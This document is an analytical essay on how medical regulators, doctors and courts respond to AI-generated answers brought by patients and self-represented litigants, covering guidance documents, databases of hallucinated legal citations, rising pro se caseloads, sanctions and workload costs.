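Medical regulators have written mostly about the AI that doctors use. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) covers AI in medical devices, note-taking tools and systems that manage a clinic's inbox. Doctors must check an AI's output as far as reasonably practicable. If they don't follow an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, they should write their reasoning in the notes. The Council gives no instructions about AI answers that patients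 bring.

Oddly, under the guidance, a doctor who overrules her clinic's software about a possible blood clot should record why, but she doesn't have to if the same suggestion came from her patient's phone. If the rule covered both, she would only have to write one more line, such as "Chatbot suggested a clot; unlikely because the muscle is tender and the oxygen level is normal." The patient and the next doctor could read it later.

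According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors that they are responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. The same principle presumably applies when a doctor acts on advice a patient got from a chatbot, so she couldn't defend a bad prescription by saying that ChatGPT had suggested it.

*Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* (Lee, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by emergency physicians, offers the closest thing to guidance on patients' own AI answers. It suggests that doctors acknowledge the patient's initiative, listen respectfully, assess whether the information is accurate and relevant, and explain the limits of AI answers. The advice is sensible, but it is only one paragraph in a paper mostly about searching the medical literature, and no regulator enforces it.

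Professional bodies have said more to patients. The American Medical Association's *AI chatbots for health* says that chatbots can complement a doctor but not replace one, that they are not for emergencies, and that their privacy protections may be weaker than a medical practice's. The privacy risk is another reason to limit any duty to share a conversation to the relevant part. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also advised that chatbots shouldn't replace professional advice, in response to a survey of 2,000 UK patients by Semble, which sells software to private clinics. Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media for health* reports that 30% of those surveyed would consult AI or social media rather than wait to see a clinician. The MHRA's advice is hard for these patients to follow because their appointments are weeks away.

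The American Medical Association has also asked Congress to impose duties on developers of mental health chatbots. According to Medical Economics, developers would have to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, undergo Food and Drug Administration review when a chatbot moves into diagnosis or treatment, detect crises, and limit advertising. None of these duties would require a chatbot to show its sources.

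### Counting invented citations

Courts have had to go further than clinics, because a filing that cites an invented case is a written record the other side can check. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) wrote about him on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

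People without lawyers account for most of the American entries. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found self-represented litigants in 885 (59%) of the 1,492 US entries and lawyers in 587. In Canada, people without lawyers had submitted the fictitious cases in 113 (82%) of the 138 decisions that National Magazine's article covers. A separate British list by the barrister Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

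These numbers are small next to the number of cases. Self-represented people brought or defended 41,490 civil cases in US federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. Even if all 885 American entries had come from those cases, they would make up about 2% of them. The true rate of invented citations could be higher, because the database leaves out fakes that no judge noticed or mentioned. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

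The count is also falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure makes the drop look larger than it is, because decisions reach the database late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and Robert's article, and at least 33 of those must date from before the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, developers have done more than penalties to reduce invented citations, which is a point in favour of putting duties on developers.

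### More people arriving without lawyers

For judges, the growing number of people who represent themselves in court may be a larger change than the invented citations that make the news. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Cases with a self-represented party made up about 11% of the total for nearly two decades, then 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is setting out the facts in the expected form. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

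Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which record everything filed or ordered in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases had 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of such cases per court must have grown by about 87%. Most of the extra work therefore comes from the additional cases, and the rest from more entries per case. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, by 23%.

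The new cases don't look much worse than the old ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. If chatbots had mostly been leading people to file hopeless lawsuits, dismissals should have risen more.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other causes. Household debt was climbing, and in 2025 federal agencies dropped many of the cases they used to bring on behalf of ordinary people. The dropped cases fit the 2025 jump well, but debt fits less well because the self-represented share was still only 11.4% in 2023. *A Response* also objects to calling these litigants a burden when many had no other way into court. That objection is fair, because a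 judge's workload can rise without anyone having done something wrong.

The pattern across types of case suggests that drafting help matters. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compares the share of plaintiffs without lawyers in 2025 with the average for 2010 to 2022. The share rose most in suits that consist largely of drafting. It rose by 2.5 percentage points in contract cases and 0.5 in intellectual property cases, but fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in social security appeals, where representatives working for capped fees handle most claims. People seem to go without a lawyer less often where they can get one cheaply.

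A judge should take a well-organised complaint as evidence of a good drafting tool rather than a strong case. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used features of the writing to flag complaints that an AI had probably drafted. The flagged complaints cited more law, yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. The flags are imperfect, and people with weak cases may be the ones who rely most on AI. Steven Hinkley, a judge in Alberta, said in Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* that "the format gap has closed". That makes filings easier for him to read, but it also removes one sign that a person is out of their depth.

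### When judges penalise

A judge can usually disregard a faulty citation and still consider the person's case, because most arguments don't depend on every authority cited for them. If a landlord gave too little notice, that remains true even if the precedent the tenant cited doesn't exist. In December 2024 a federal court in Washington, DC, found seemingly fabricated cases in a self-represented plaintiff's complaint. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the judge said AI may be a valuable tool, especially for such litigants, warned the plaintiff to verify every citation, and went on with the case. An Alberta court in 2025 disregarded a self-represented party's fabricated citations, according to Charlotin's entry on the decision.

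US federal judges must read self-represented people's filings charitably, and they often overlook technical defects, but courts haven't extended that leniency to invented law. In *Sheerer v. Panas*, decided in March 2026, a California appeal court held that its rules on fake citations also apply to people without lawyers. California Attorney's Fees, a legal blog, notes that the court imposed no penalty in that case but warned litigants to be truthful as well as careful.

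Oscar Brownfield, who was suing his employer in Oklahoma without a lawyer, filed a motion that cited fictitious cases while asking the court to penalise the other side's lawyers for making false claims. The defence wanted $7,000 for the time it had spent. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge fined him $500. That is lenient to Brownfield, but if the defence's figure is right, his employer bore most of the cost of his mistake. Some judges have been much harsher, and Canadian litigants have had claims dismissed over citations that didn't exist.

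How a person responds once the mistake is discovered also matters, at least for lawyers. Vaquill describes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In Oregon, lawyers deleted their fake cases but kept the legal claims they had cited them to support, and the judge called it a cover-up. A layperson in the same position should withdraw the citation, and also the point it was meant to support unless she can find real support for it.

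Courts still disagree about how much checking to demand of people without legal training. The Australian legal magazine Hearsay discusses whether Queensland should require them to verify AI-generated references, as it already requires of lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American state amended its rules that year to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That is a reasonable limit on what to demand of laypeople. Anyone with internet access can search a free database for a case name in about a minute. Deciding whether the case supports the argument takes legal training, and fining laypeople for getting that wrong would penalize them for not having it.

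Hinkley thinks the harder problem is the litigant whose citations are real but whose argument is wrong from the first step. In National Magazine's *AI blindness in the courtroom*, he describes people who arrive sure of a conclusion but can't explain how they reached it. He says judges owe it to them to recognize what has happened and to explain things slowly and plainly, without humiliating them. He concedes that "the system does not have the slack to absorb it".

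### Finding the time

Doctors have even less time to spare than judges. At the Sichuan hospital where Chen and colleagues ran their experiment, a consultation lasts about nine minutes. Suppose a doctor there sees 40 patients a day and 12 of them bring an AI answer. If reading the chat, looking up one source and explaining her view take six extra minutes for each of the 12, she needs another 72 minutes, the length of eight appointments. Without extra time, she has to take those minutes from patients who may never have used a chatbot, or skip these duties.

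Sending the doctor the conversation before the visit is the option with the most evidence. In the Boston clinic study, doctors who read a transcript beforehand mostly found it helpful. But a physician also watched every chat, so the clinic moved work to someone else without showing that it saved any. A doctor who receives 12 transcripts the night before still has to read them, probably at home.

Doctors should be paid for this reading. At the £2 a minute assumed earlier, 72 minutes a day would cost £144. The argument for paying is one of fairness, and no trial supports it. A fee for each transcript would reward clinics for collecting long ones, whereas a paid, protected half-hour each day would push doctors to read the parts that matter.

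Courts can't add time so easily because, as Shah and Levy point out, only Congress can add federal judges. They suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a triage procedure, or relaxing the limits on judges' own use of AI. In either setting, the quick checks are the easiest to delegate. A clerk can confirm that a case exists, and a pharmacist can look up whether two drugs interact. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that help anyone check whether a case exists. Neither the clerk nor the pharmacist should have to decide whether the answer fits the particular person, so they need a quick way to pass that question back.

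Patient communities already do some of this work unpaid. A study by He of the lymphoma forum House086 examined 337 threads that mentioned AI since ChatGPT's release. Other members responded at least partly to what the person wanted in 81.6% of the threads, but fully in only 19%. People whom AI had overwhelmed nearly always got some response. In one thread, a young caregiver had asked an AI about a parent's scan and read that survival was unlikely. Members described their own fear and recovery, and persuaded the caregiver to wait for the laboratory results and a specialist.

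The same members rarely examined the AI's answer. They left it unaddressed in 73.3% of threads, and in 71.1% of those where someone had asked them to weigh conflicting sources. They sometimes responded very well without examining it. When an AI recommended a treatment that a patient's doctor had advised against, experienced members explained that one form of the treatment was risky for people with weak immune systems and another wasn't, and doctors elsewhere later acted in line with that advice. The researcher coded the threads with an AI model and checked them alone, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between the two kinds of response is wide.

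A forum also has weaknesses that a clinic would have to watch. One promotional-style account recommended the same two AI tools in near-identical posts across unrelated threads, and He excluded its 45 records from the analysis. In another thread, an AI's alarming interpretation of a blood test had frightened a patient, and a member replied that the AI had probably misread the report. He checked the uploaded image and found no such error. The result was worryingly low, and the patient needed a doctor to look at it.
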